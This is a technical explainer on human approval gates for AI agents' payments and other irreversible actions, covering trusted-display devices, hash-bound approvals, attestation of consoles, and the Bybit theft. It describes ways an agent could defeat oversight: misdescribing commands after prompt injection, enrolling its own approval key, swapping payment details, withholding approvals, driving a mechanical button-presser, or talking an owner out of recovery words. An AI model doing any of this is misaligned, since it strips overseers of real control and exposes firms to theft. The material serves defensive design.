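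A confirmation button without a screen fails because pressing it confirms that the owner agreed to something, but not what they agreed to. The agent can display a $480 bill on the computer while sending a $4,800 payment to the device, and the owner's press then approves the larger amount. With a trusted display, the same press is enough because the owner can see what the device is about to sign.

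Designers of payment cards faced this problem in the 1990s. In *Smart Cards in Hostile Environments* (1996), Gobioff, Smith and colleagues described a corrupt shop terminal that shows the customer a $10 watch battery while charging their card $1,000 for a gold watch. The card has no screen, so the customer can't tell. They derived the same rule, that trusted output plus one bit of trusted input gives trusted input, and noted that pulling the card out of the reader can serve as the bit. In *Hand-Held Computers Can Be Better Smart Cards* (1999), Balfanz and Felten noted that an application could make a smart card sign any message at any time without its owner's knowledge, and proposed replacing the card with a hand-held computer that had its own screen. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) applies the rule to AI agents: a confirmation card on the agent's own machine stops being trustworthy when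 the agent compromises that machine, however carefully the card is designed.

### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues applied both conditions to devices in use today. They counted a property only if the gate can verify it, so even an excellent screen does not count if the gate has no evidence that it exists. In the last column, "weak" means that the device works if the owner is honest, and "strong" means that it works even if the owner tries to hand approval to the agent.

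| Device | Display | Input | Key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | Agent can imitate and may read it | Typed into the computer | None | Fails |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Never shows the action | Typed into the computer | Shared secret, displayed on the computer at setup | Fails |
| Push-approval app, strictest settings | Trusted, not private | Trusted (fingerprint or face) | Not attested | Fails |
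| World app | Trusted, on a generous reading | Screen tap, not trusted | Attested, encumbered | Fails |
| FIDO2 security key | None | Trusted button | Attested, encumbered | Fails |
| Bank card reader with card | Trusted, private | Trusted keypad | Bank installs it; owner can lend it | Weak |
| Wultra Talisman | Trusted, private | Trusted confirmation by PIN | Attested, encumbered | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax with a purpose-built app | Trusted, private | Trusted | Attested, encumbered | Strong |
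| Countersign phone app | Trusted, not private | Trusted (fingerprint or face) | Attested, encumbered | Strong |

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign as a prototype for phones and Ledger's hardware wallets. No app that Ledger ships today qualifies. The Talisman is a USB device with a screen and keypad that banks and large companies issue to their own customers. So buying a strong device isn't enough for a small firm, because its bank and storage provider would have to support it.

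Some of these failures are worse than others. Emailed codes and authenticator apps fail on every approval because nothing ties the code to a specific payment. NIST describes the purpose of an out-of-band secret as verifying that somebody possesses a device, which doesn't show that the person agreed to a payment.

Push approval, in which the user sees the action on a phone and confirms it there, comes much closer. Breckenridge and colleagues use Duo Mobile as their example and conclude that it fails, because the computer displays an activation code at setup and an agent that reads the code can enrol its own key. They grant that a company willing to trust Duo to check devices and report honestly could get the strong form on Android, though it would have no proof to show anyone else. A small firm could reasonably accept that, especially if it enrolled the phone before installing the agent and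 switched off the fallbacks to text messages and phone calls.

World's app, which gives people a credential after an iris scan, fails because its default confirmation is a tap on the screen, which software can imitate. Security keys, the small USB devices that protect well against stolen passwords, also fail because they have no screen and depend on the computer to describe what the owner is approving. Ganesan's passkey-signed mandates have the same weakness if the agent has administrator rights, which Ganesan assumes it lacks. The computer can then show one mandate and request a signature for another.

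With the bank card reader, the owner enters the payment details and a PIN on the reader, then types the resulting code into the computer. The card's key isn't attested in the usual sense, but the bank can trust it just as much because the bank wrote it into the card and delivered the card without involving the computer.

A device can meet every requirement in the table and still be badly made. In *Optimised to Fail*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson reverse-engineered the British version of these readers and found numerous weaknesses caused by design errors. *Designed to Fail* (2012) disproves a manufacturer's claim that its USB-connected reader, which the Dutch bank ABN-AMRO used, was the most secure "sign-what-you-see" device ever.

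### Approvers who hand the job to the agent

Suppose the owner makes the bookkeeper responsible for approving payments with a bank card reader that can connect to the computer. After a few weeks, the bookkeeper gets tired of approving each payment, leaves the card in the connected reader and tells the agent the PIN. The gate keeps receiving valid approvals and can't detect that nobody is reviewing the payments. The reader therefore achieves only weak I-HITL.

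Strong I-HITL requires Theorem 7's conditions to hold whatever the human does. The bookkeeper must be unable to copy the key, enrol a second device for the agent, mirror the screen to the computer or switch off the fingerprint check. A bookkeeper with a strong device can still approve every request without reading it, but they can't give the agent a way to approve requests without them, and they can't plausibly blame the agent afterwards.

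The weak form is mostly adequate for owners guarding their own money, since they have little reason to bypass their own gate. However, Breckenridge and colleagues mention that language models can deceive and steer people, and an honest owner may well reveal the recovery words if the agent explains convincingly that it needs them. Strong devices have no recovery words to reveal, but an owner who loses the device can't restore the key and has to enrol a new one.

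Even the strong form doesn't establish which person approved. The bookkeeper could give the device to a colleague, and only a biometric check on every approval would stop the colleague from approving actions with it. The model avoids this problem by assuming one human and one device that belong together. Real firms have to create that link at enrolment, for instance in a session that began before the agent had any control over the computer.

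### What the model leaves out

The owner needs to understand the action they are confirming. A device that displays "delete vol-8f2c" shows the exact action, so approval-binding holds, but the owner may not know that this is the last backup. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) argues that requiring human approval is insufficient unless the approver sees faithful evidence of the action. Faithful evidence can still be unintelligible. The paper also tests its interface with a simulated human, so it doesn't measure how many bad requests a real person would catch.

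**Rubber-stamping.** In the model, approving without reading still counts as approval. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that strong I-HITL could help companies prove compliance with human-oversight laws such as the EU's AI Act, but add that it would not be evidence that the human paid due attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* allows for inattentive approvers but represents them with simulations and language models, which the paper acknowledges are not evidence about people.

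The gate's policy determines which actions need approval. If the firm's list omits switching off the backup schedule, the agent can do that without approval, and the theorems still hold. Protecting something on the owner's computer also requires a gate there that the agent can't reach. The model assumes that such a gate exists.

Each proof of approval covers one action, and the agent can hold proofs back. Suppose the owner approves two requests, one to make a new backup and one to delete the old one. If the agent delivers only the second approval, the firm is left with no backup, even though the owner approved every action that was carried out. The owner could avoid this by approving both steps as a single action, with the gate checking that the new backup exists before it deletes the old one.

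**Robots that press buttons.** Giving an agent a mechanical finger to press a simple button looks fairly easy. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that an agent cannot touch anything, and they call the finger a significant barrier, though they concede that a motivated person could supply one. Sipeed's *Finger Robot* is a motorised arm that presses a computer's power button on command, with settings for strength, speed and duration. *Auto-Presser Gives Yubikey the Finger* describes a hobbyist who 3D-printed a finger to tap a security key and controls it from the keyboard over Wi-Fi. An agent running on that computer could presumably send the same command. The hobbyist built the device for convenience, not to evade oversight, because the key was plugged into a computer on a dock and was awkward to reach.

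## Making sure the action approved is the action carried out

A suitable device gives the gate good evidence that the owner approved a request. The owner also needs an accurate description of the request, and the gate must carry out only that request. Suppose a forged invoice has led the agent to request $4,800 for a stranger's account. If the agent writes the description the owner reads, it can call the payment "March hosting bill, $4,800", and the owner will approve it, thinking it pays a bill the firm owes. If the description is accurate but nothing ties the owner's answer to it, the agent can get approval for a genuine payment and use it for the payment to the stranger.

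Many coding agents write their own approval requests. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack that exploits this, called "Lies-in-the-Loop", which the security company Checkmarx published in 2025. An attacker who has influenced the agent, for example through prompt injection, gets it to describe a harmful command as harmless, or to add so much harmless text that the command scrolls out of view. According to Weng, the vendors Checkmarx notified classed the attack as outside the threats they try to stop.

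### "What you see is what you sign"

The same problem came up in the 1990s with digital signatures on documents. Landrock and Pedersen (1998) posed it as a question in the title of *WYSIWYS*, "What you see is what you sign?" The phrase has since become the name for the requirement that the document on the signer's screen should match the one the software signs.

Strictly speaking, nobody can meet the requirement that what you see is what you sign. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, point out that a signer never sees a document's bits, only one possible representation of them. For instance, a word-processor file containing a small program can show one price on the day somebody signs it and another later. The signature stays valid because the bits haven't changed.

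The signer's computer may also display something other than what is being signed. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue in *Robust WYSIWYS* that it is extremely hard to establish whether a general-purpose computer is intact, so signing on one is "in principle" untrustworthy. Their method for a reliable display works directly only with plain ASCII text. That would be a serious restriction for contracts but almost none for payment approvals, because the firm can ban fonts, links and formatting from its approval screen and still show everything the owner needs.

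Weng sees two ways in which agents make the problem harder than it is with documents. An agent that describes its own actions may itself be the attacker, whereas the risk with documents is that an attacker has tampered with the software that displays them. An agent's action may also be a line of computer commands that somebody has disguised, while a document already means something to its signer.

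### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng's name for the missing property is Consent Integrity. It relies on a mediator, a trusted program outside the agent that intercepts each action *A* and produces a description *R*(*A*) for the approver. A system has Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

1. **Truthful rendering.** The mediator works out *R*(*A*) from *A* itself, and not from anything the agent writes about it.
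2. **Faithfulness.** *R*(*A*) includes the facts that matter for security, even if the command is disguised. Weng lists network connections and their destinations, running downloaded code, reading credentials, irreversible destruction, gaining extra privileges and writing outside the agent's workspace.
3. **Trusted path.** The approver reads *R*(*A*) and answers over a channel where the agent cannot draw, cover anything up or give the answer.
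4. **Binding to execution.** No other action runs on the consent that the approver gave for *R*(*A*).

No real system can fully meet the faithfulness condition, because no analyser can work out what every program will do. Weng therefore defines a weaker form relative to a particular analyser, and leaves the other three conditions unchanged. The weaker form requires the mediator to show every relevant fact that its analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser cannot classify something, the mediator must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk.

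The aim is to have no silent approval bypasses, which are dangerous actions that go through without the screen showing either the danger or a warning. The approver will sometimes read that the mediator can't explain an action, but should never read that a dangerous action is safe. In Weng's worked example, the agent describes a scrambled command as "Apply the recommended editor settings". The mediator unscrambles the command and reports that it downloads and runs code from the internet.

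### How much software can explain

Weng built a prototype and tested it on two public collections of commands compiled by other people. One of them, GTFOBins, catalogues ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, such as using a harmless-looking tool to read a protected file. Weng turned it into 1,330 commands involving 478 programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and passed the rest without warning.

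Of the abuses it flagged, the prototype identified a specific danger in 405 commands and marked 792 as uninspectable. For about two thirds of them, an approver would therefore have learned only that the command could not be inspected. Of the 133 abuses that passed without a flag, 85 wrote files to scratch folders, which the prototype treats as harmless.

The second collection, tldr-pages, gives examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87.0% of the collection's 28,798 commands as uninspectable and would have asked for approval of 95.9%. Some of those requests would be justified, since normal use includes deleting files and overwriting disks, but an approver who is asked about nearly every command will soon stop reading the requests.

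Both results come from the prototype's list of trusted tools. A command that uses a listed tool goes through if the prototype finds nothing wrong with it. Of the normal commands, 83.4% were uninspectable only because their tool was not on the list, while every abuse that passed silently used a tool that was. Adding a tool to the list spares the approver questions about its ordinary uses, but also lets through any abuse of it that the analyser doesn't recognise.

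A better analyser helps somewhat. Silent passes fell from 15.0% after Weng made the prototype detect more kinds of writes outside the workspace, detect any tool reading credentials, and inspect nested commands. Weng still concludes that software that only inspects commands at the boundary cannot avoid the trade-off.

The prototype also caught all 22 deceptive commands in a set that Weng wrote. This is weak evidence, as Weng acknowledges, because an earlier version also scored perfectly on its own test set but missed common abuses.

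None of these tests covers a whole approval system. Weng assumed the trusted path and assumed that the agent could not bypass the mediator. The deceptive agent was a stand-in program that gave a false description, not a live commercial agent. So the percentages measure how well software can explain commands to an approver whom the agent cannot deceive in other ways.

They are discouraging for an agent that can type any command. The small firm's gate can be much simpler if it accepts only a few fixed operations. A `pay_invoice` request always has the same fields, and a few lines of ordinary code can display them accurately every time. The firm should therefore give its agent a narrow tool for each irreversible action and refuse general commands that would have the same effect.

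### Binding the approval to the $4,800 payment

*OASNT* (Thallapelly, August 2026) and *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, August 2026) propose detailed methods for tying an approval to one action. Both use roughly the following sequence, shown here for the firm's invoice with invented names and numbers.

1. **Put the action in a standard form.** The gate writes the request it is holding as a record with fixed field names in a fixed order:

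```
{"amount":"4800.00","currency":"USD","from_account":"20011904",
 "invoice":"2207","operation":"pay_invoice",
 "supplier":"Northfield Hosting","to_account":"40017731"}
```

2. **Hash it.** The gate computes the SHA-256 hash of this record (without the line breaks, which are only there to fit the page).
3. **Display it.** The gate sends the whole record to the owner's device, which computes the hash again and builds its display from that same record. Schrock forbids building it from a separately supplied description. If the agent wants to add a reason, the device shows it as the agent's claim.
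4. **Sign it.** If the owner agrees, the device signs the hash together with a nonce, an expiry time and the name of the gate.
5. **Recompute at execution.** Just before paying, the gate makes a new record from the request it is about to send to the bank, hashes it and compares the result with the signed hash.
6. **Use the approval once.** The gate marks the nonce as used and sends the payment.

The standard form must give each action a single text that no other action shares. If two programs write the amount differently, as "4800" and "4800.00", the gate refuses a valid approval, which is inconvenient but safe. It is worse if two different actions produce the same text. Thallapelly's format joins fields with `&` and `=`, and puts a backslash before either character when it appears inside a value. Without the backslash, a payment with the note "March&to_account=999" would look the same as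 one with the note "March" and a separate account field.

At step 5, the gate must not fill in the new record from values that came with the approval. If it did, it would only be comparing the approval with itself, and the request to the bank could contain anything.

Thallapelly has the gate record the nonce (step 6) only after every other check has passed. Otherwise, someone who sees an approval in transit could change one character and submit the altered copy. Its signature would fail, but the gate would already have recorded the nonce and would reject the real approval as a repeat. The gate also has to check and record the nonce in one indivisible step, as Schrock requires, so that two copies arriving together can't both pass.

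Even with a perfect match, facts on the screen, such as how many other backups remain, may no longer be true. Salfeld-Nebgen and Thallapelly both want the gate to check such facts again before acting. Thallapelly also suggests that an approval expire within two minutes. That time starts when the device issues the approval, not when the request arrives, so it doesn't limit how long the approver has to decide. In Schrock's example, the approver has 15 minutes from when the request goes out, so an approver in a long meeting could miss the deadline.

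### What goes wrong if the account is missing

The hash protects only what is in the record. For the invoice, the approval needs to cover these fields:

| Field | Where it goes | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Hashed record | An approval for one payment starts a monthly one |
| Recipient's account | Hashed record | The money goes to anyone |
| Amount | Hashed record | $4,800 becomes $48,000 |
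| Currency | Hashed record | 4,800 dollars become 4,800 pounds |
| Invoice number | Hashed record | The agent uses the approval for another $4,800 bill from the same supplier |
| Firm's own account | Hashed record | The payment comes out of the payroll account |
| Gate | Signed with the hash | A second gate accepts the same approval |
| Nonce | Signed with the hash | The agent uses the approval again next month |
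| Expiry | Signed with the hash | The agent holds the approval back until the firm has cancelled the order |

The recipient's account is the easiest of these to overlook, because people think of a payment as going to a name. Suppose the firm's record contains only the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. A forged invoice copies all three from a real one but gives a stranger's account number. The device shows "Northfield Hosting, $4,800.00, invoice 2207", which is what the owner expects, so the owner signs. The gate hashes the same three fields and finds a match. It sends the bank the full request, including the stranger's account number, and the bank pays the stranger. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh, and the log records an approved payment to the hosting company.

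If the agent can edit the firm's address book, hashing a supplier's entry number would leave the same hole, because the agent could change the account after the owner has approved "supplier 14". The gate has to look up the account number first, then display and hash that number. Similarly, an approval to run a script should cover the script's contents, not just its filename.

Putting the account number in the record protects the firm only against a change after approval. If the stranger's account was in the request from the start, the device displays it correctly and the owner has to notice that it is wrong, but few people know their suppliers' account numbers. The gate can help by checking the number against a list of earlier payments that the agent cannot edit, and showing "New account for this supplier" at the top of the screen if the number is not on the list.

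Schrock's example of a $2.4 million transfer replaces the account number with a salted hash, a hash of the number combined with a random value, so that outsiders who see the record can't work out the account. The hash binds the payment to the account as firmly as the number would. But the approver can't read the account number from the hash, so their device also needs the actual number and the random value to show where the money is going.

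### Dynamic linking, a binding rule already in law

European banks already have to bind approvals to payments in this way, under a rule called dynamic linking in Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2018/389. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both, and the provider may accept only a code that matches what the payer agreed to. The requirement comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive and covers remote electronic payments, according to a Q&A from the EBA, the EU's banking regulator.

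This is close to the firm's sequence, with the amount and the payee as the only compulsory fields. It doesn't cover deleting backups or sending messages.

The rules are looser for batches of payments. According to the EBA, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this would allow somebody to move money between payees. If the firm pays $4,800 to its hosting company and $200 to its window cleaner, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees. A gate can prevent this by hashing every line of the batch. That is no harder for a computer than hashing one line, but it is much harder to get a person to read a thousand lines.

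EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for the directive in November 2025, and the texts were still awaiting formal adoption in April 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

### Three proposed formats for an approval

No standard yet covers approvals of agents' actions in general. OASNT, Schrock's EMILIA Protocol (EP) authorization receipts and an older proposal, *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), are all Internet-Drafts proposed by individuals. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and publication implies no endorsement. The IETF lists CHEQ as expired and archived since April 2026.

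| | CHEQ | OASNT | EP receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 00, October 2025 | 02, August 2026 | 12, August 2026 |
| Who signs | The service that will act, then a confirmation server after the user clicks | A key in secure hardware on the user's device | Each approver's own key, preferably in hardware |
| How the object identifies the action | Readable list of the operation and its details | Hash | Hash |
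| How it covers the displayed text | Names and descriptions are in the signed list | Separate hash, always required | Separate hash, required only if the recipient's policy demands it |
| Limit to one recipient | Names the operation's web address | Optional hash of the exact web request, compulsory if the recipient is authorising one | Recipient's address, required |
| Nonce and expiry | Neither in the example | Both | Both |
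| Signature method | "TBD" | One fixed method | Depends on the type of key |

Rosenberg and colleagues designed CHEQ to guard against honest mistakes, such as a banking agent making up an account number. The bank writes the signed list from the request it received, so the customer sees the made-up number and can reject it. For sensitive payments, the bank can ask the customer for the account number directly, so the model never handles it. But the customer confirms by logging in and clicking a button on a web page, and the draft includes no check that a human clicked it, so an agent with access to the customer's logged-in browser could confirm its own payment.

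In OASNT, the approver's device signs a hash of the action and a hash of the text on the screen. Thallapelly regards the second hash as essential because a system that binds only the action would accept an approval if somebody recomputed the action's hash after the person had approved something else. One of the draft's test cases requires the gate to refuse a correct action hash paired with the hash of a different text.

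The second hash adds limited protection. It catches a fault or an intrusion that affects one part of the device but not the part that draws the screen. A fully compromised device can still show the wrong text and compute the hash of the right text, because OASNT generates the text from the action by a fixed rule. Thallapelly accepts that the hash cannot prove that the device showed the right text or that anyone read it. The device also reports whether its software seems intact, but compromised software could also report that it is intact.

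EP receipts have the most thorough rules for approvals by several people. Suppose the firm requires two partners to approve any payment above $4,000. The agent could submit the same payment twice, get one partner's approval on each request, and combine them. To prevent this, the gate or another party it trusts chooses a random value for each attempt. Every approver signs that value, and the gate rejects approvals whose values differ. Schrock also bars whoever requested the action from approving it.

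The service that passes requests to approvers is a weak point. It can't forge an approver's signature, but if it controls the list of approved keys, it can add its own key under a partner's name. Schrock wants the organisation itself to sign that list. If the service controls the software that draws the approver's screen, it can show one action and collect a signature for another, which Schrock calls "the gravest risk in this protocol". For the largest payments, the draft requires a second screen that the service did not write, showing at least the amount and the recipient. The formal proofs accompanying the draft cover rules such as using an approval only once, but not what appears on a screen.

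### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Bybit required several people to approve transfers from the targeted wallet, and they signed with hardware devices. Their computers showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but their devices signed a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Sygnia and Verichains, the forensic investigators Bybit hired, traced the deception to malicious code in the web page the approvers used, which belonged to Safe, the wallet software supplier.

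The wallet carried out exactly what the approvers had signed, so the theft required no stolen key or forged signature. In Weng's terms, the binding held, but the description failed because it came from the compromised page. Requiring several approvers added little because they all relied on that page.

Weng's treatment of hardware wallets as the easy case, in which a little decoding makes a transaction readable, holds for simple transfers. For a complicated transaction, the device may show only raw data or a hash, and a person who can't interpret either will rely on what the computer shows. A gate can guard against this by not requesting approval for any action that the approver's device can't show in full and in plain words. The firm's $4,800 payment, for example, can be shown in seven short lines.

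## Remote operator consoles that prove what software they run

Bybit's approvers read each transfer on a web page, and nothing outside the page checked whether its code still matched what the supplier had written. An attested console has to pass such a check before the gate accepts an answer from it.

### How a device shows what it is running

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334, 2023) distinguishes three main roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, the verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide what the device may do. In the small firm's case, the owner's console is the attester and the gate is the relying party. The gate can also act as verifier, or a company such as Google can fill that role.

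Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, describe how this works on a computer with a trusted platform module (TPM), the secure chip found in many PCs:

1. While the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The firmware hashes the bootloader, for example, and the bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system. This is called measured boot.
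2. The verifier sends a nonce as a challenge.
3. The chip signs the nonce and its record of the hashes with a key that never leaves it. A certificate from the manufacturer lets the verifier confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the record with reference values, which are the results it expects from software it accepts.
5. The relying party applies its own rules to the verdict and decides.

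The chip doesn't store the hashes from step 1 as a list. It folds each new hash *h* into a register *r*:

*r* ← SHA-256(*r* ‖ *h*),

where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears the registers used at startup. A malicious bootloader therefore can't hide, because the firmware has recorded its hash before it runs.

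No earlier program measures the first program that runs at startup. Manufacturers usually make that program hard or impossible to change, but the verifier has to trust them on this. The nonce shows only that the chip signed the record today, but the hashes in the record may date from a restart three weeks ago.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two models for checking a console's evidence. In the background-check model, the console sends its evidence to the gate, which forwards it to a verifier. In the passport model, the console sends its evidence directly to the verifier and receives a signed result to present to the gate. The console can reuse that result, so the gate needs a limit on how old a result it will accept.

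### Why the evidence is not an approval

In *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads*, an individual proposal to the IETF, Das (2026) compares two transfers that one attested program might request, one of 100 to account A and one of 100,000 to account B. The machine is the same in both cases, and the evidence about it is equally good, but the program may have read outside data between the two requests.

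For the same reason, the firm would gain little by attesting its agent and removing the approver, because an unmodified agent still passes attestation after reading a forged invoice.

The gate therefore needs both evidence about the device and the approver's signature on one exact payment, and it must verify that they came from the same device. Otherwise an attacker could combine genuine evidence from the owner's console with a signature made elsewhere. The usual solution is to create the signing key inside the console and make the attestation cover that key.

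### The $4,800 invoice on an Android phone

Breckenridge and colleagues' prototype, Countersign, does this on an ordinary Android phone. Its core logic takes about 150 lines of code in the phone app and 1,000 on the server, and they tested it end to end on a Pixel 7. Suppose the firm's payments gate supports it.

**Enrolment.** The owner installs the app, and the gate sends it a random challenge. The app creates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware and obtains a certificate chain for it that leads back to Google's root key. The certificate records which app created the key, that the key cannot leave the hardware, and that every use requires a fingerprint or face check. The app also obtains a verdict from Google's Play Integrity service, tied to the same challenge. The verdict covers whether the phone is a certified model with an unmodified system and recent security patches, and whether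 the app matches the version on Google Play. If the certificate chain and verdict are in order, the gate stores the public key as the owner's.

When the agent asks to pay the invoice, the gate holds the payment and sends the full record with a nonce to the owner's phone. The message may travel through the office computer, where the agent could change the account number. If the owner misses the change and signs the altered record, the signature won't match the payment the gate is holding.

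Countersign shows the supplier, the account number, the amount and the other fields. A hostile app on the phone might try to draw a false amount over the real one, so Countersign blocks such overlays. When the owner answers, it also checks that its own window is in front and unobscured.

To release the held payment, the owner touches the fingerprint sensor. The sensor sends its reading to the secure hardware, not to Android, so software that can tap the screen cannot fake the touch. The hardware permits one signature, and the app signs the exact text it displayed. The phone returns the signature with a new Play Integrity verdict. The gate checks both and compares the signed text with the held payment. It sends the $4,800 if nothing is missing and everything matches, and refuses otherwise.

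The weak point is that the secure hardware can verify that a fingerprint matched, but not what the owner saw on the screen. An attacker who had taken over Android itself could therefore display one payment and have the key sign another. Countersign relies on the verdict on Android's integrity to protect against this, so it gets a new verdict for every approval.

Even a new verdict partly describes the phone as it was at startup, because Android measures its system only then. A takeover after that can go unnoticed until the next restart. Restarting the phone before a large approval is an easy way to shorten that period.

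### What an iPhone can't prove

Countersign also runs on iPhones, but the gate gets less evidence there. Apple's App Attest service confirms that a genuine copy of the app is running on a genuine Apple device. It doesn't cover the operating system, so the gate can't detect a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on what software can do.

The face check is also less certain, because an App Attest key cannot require one before each use. Countersign therefore creates a second key that does, and uses the App Attest key to vouch for it. The gate can verify which app created the second key, but it has to trust the app that the key requires a face check.

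Apple issues the attestation only once, so a phone enrolled in January and jailbroken in March would still satisfy the gate in June. One advantage of the iPhone is that iOS never lets one app draw over another, so Countersign needs no defence against overlays.

An iPhone is probably good enough for an owner guarding their own money, since an agent would need a serious flaw in iOS to jailbreak it. It is a poorer choice for a bookkeeper who might want to hand the job to the agent, because the bookkeeper could jailbreak the phone on purpose and the gate would not detect it.

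### Android Protected Confirmation

Android Protected Confirmation, a feature for supported phones running Android 9 or later, had already tied the user's answer to what the screen showed. According to Android's documentation, it drew the prompt in the trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that runs separately from Android. It was meant to stay secure even if an attacker had compromised Android's kernel.

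Android's *ConfirmationPrompt* page gives the procedure. For the invoice it would go like this:

1. At enrolment, the app creates a key that works only for confirmed prompts. The gate checks the key's certificate and stores the public half.
2. The gate sends a nonce. The app passes it on with the text to display, such as "Pay Northfield Hosting $4,800.00, account 40017731".
3. The protected environment displays the text. If the owner confirms, it returns the text and the nonce together in one block of data.
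4. The app has the key sign this block and sends it to the gate, which checks the signature, the nonce and the text before paying.

The documentation warns developers that checking the text is vital, because the user has approved only the text. The nonce travels in an extra-data field that the user never sees. If a developer put the payment details in that field and displayed only "Confirm your order", the user's signature would cover an amount and an account that never appeared on the screen.

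The confirmation button was as well protected as the display. Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* guide required manufacturers to ensure that no component under the kernel's control could drive the wire from a physical confirmation button, so that malware controlling Android could not fake a press.

The feature failed commercially. In a code change marking it as deprecated, Android's developers explained that manufacturers each had to maintain a substantial amount of display code in the protected environment, which was expensive, and couldn't share that code. App developers hadn't adopted the feature either. They could instead use alternatives such as keys that require a fingerprint, which Android's developers described as less secure but more widespread. Countersign uses one of these alternatives.

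Its formal status is less clear. Android later reversed that code change to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation", and the developer page, updated in February 2026, has no deprecation notice. Breckenridge and colleagues treat the feature as deprecated and urge phone makers to supply a replacement. Either way, too few phones support it for a firm to rely on it.

Its prompt may also be unavailable while accessibility services are running. That keeps out agents that operate the phone through those services, but it could exclude an approver who needs a screen reader, a drawback that a successor would need to fix.

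### A workstation used only for approvals

A larger company could give its approvers a separate computer for approvals. It would start only software the company had signed, run only the approval program, with no email, browser or agent, and connect only to the gate. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar use of attestation for power grids and chemical plants, where equipment accepts commands only from devices that meet the operator's policy.

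Measured boot as described above stops at the kernel, so the workstation also has to measure the approval program. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can do this by hashing programs and adding the results to the TPM's registers. Attesting only the signing module would not be enough, because an unmeasured program could still draw the screen. Sasaki and colleagues describe the same problem with enclaves, which are protected areas inside some processors. An enclave can pass attestation even when a malicious program is calling it, because the evidence covers only the enclave.

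The TPM can also seal the approval key, so that it releases the key only while the registers hold their expected values. If somebody starts the workstation from a USB stick to get at the key, the registers will hold different values and the TPM won't release it.

A workstation of this kind can use a cheap security key, because the workstation supplies the trusted display that the key lacks. The approver then touches the key to confirm what they have read on that display.

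The main drawback is upkeep. Every software update changes a hash, and the company has to add the new value to its list before installing the update. Sasaki and colleagues cite tests of Keylime, an open-source system for this kind of checking, in which unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms. The tests also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade detection. Someone also has to restart the workstation regularly, because after a month of running, its evidence about the kernel is a month old.

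Remote support is a security gap that is easy to overlook. If the list of accepted programs includes the company's remote-desktop tool, the workstation will pass attestation while an AI agent with the IT department's password controls the mouse. The list should leave such tools out, even though somebody will then have to fix the machine in person.

The table shows what information the gate receives from each console and what it still has to trust. The last column omits the approval program, which all four consoles depend on.

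| Console | What the evidence covers | What the gate still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone with Countersign | Key in hardware with a fingerprint or face check; genuine app; system unmodified at the last restart | Google's servers and root key; Android since the last restart |
| iPhone with Countersign | Genuine app on a genuine device at enrolment | Apple's servers and root key; iOS since enrolment, including the face check |
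| Ledger wallet with Countersign | Key in a genuine device, used by the right app | Ledger's root key at enrolment; the device's firmware |
| Dedicated workstation | Hashes of the startup software and the approval program | The TPM's maker; the operating system since the last restart; whoever edits the list of accepted hashes |

The small firm should choose a phone or a hardware wallet. The owner already has a phone, and Google keeps track of which versions of Android are genuine. The workstation's main advantage is that little else runs on it. The owner's phone opens messages and web pages from strangers all day, which gives an attacker many more ways in.

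### Where the console stands

Since 2025, researchers have used physical attacks to extract secrets from server chips and, on some chips, to forge attestation (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026).

A thief working with an agent can open a computer's case, even though the agent can't. The company should therefore keep a console workstation in a locked room on its own premises, and run the console as a virtual machine on somebody else's server only if it trusts whoever guards the building. Sakurai argues that well-guarded data centres are much harder to attack this way, but standard attestation doesn't show which building a chip is in. An attacker can buy the same model of server, break into it at home and present it as the company's.

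Sakurai's remedy is for the owner to sign a certificate for each machine's chip identifier. The verifier then checks that the owner has certified the identifier in the evidence. This took about five milliseconds longer than ordinary attestation on the two Intel systems in Sakurai's tests. The owner can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip's maker. If a machine is stolen, the owner has to do this promptly, because the certificate remains valid until it is revoked.

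A firm with one phone can do the equivalent by accepting answers only from the key it enrolled. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a manufacturer's endorsement covers every healthy device of that make, while a company usually wants to admit only the devices it owns.

### Attestation in the record of what happened

If the $4,800 payment turns out to be fraudulent, the firm may want to know whether the owner approved a bad invoice or somebody tampered with the console. The gate can help by storing the signed record with the evidence that came with it.

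In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) examines what hardware attestation can add to a log of an AI agent's actions. The log alone is weak evidence because the software under suspicion writes it. Signing an entry proves that the holder of a key wrote it, but not which program held the key. Sokolov therefore has a TPM sign a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh nonce along with the machine's registers, one of which contains a measurement of the AI model.

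Sokolov tested this in four cases. With the expected software and a new nonce, the verdict was "attested". Changing the model's measurement produced "contested", and replaying an old signature produced "expired". The check rejected a forged outcome paired with a genuine signature. The experiment shows that the procedure works, but it used a software-emulated TPM and a placeholder for the model's measurement, so it does not show whether the procedure would survive an attack on real hardware.

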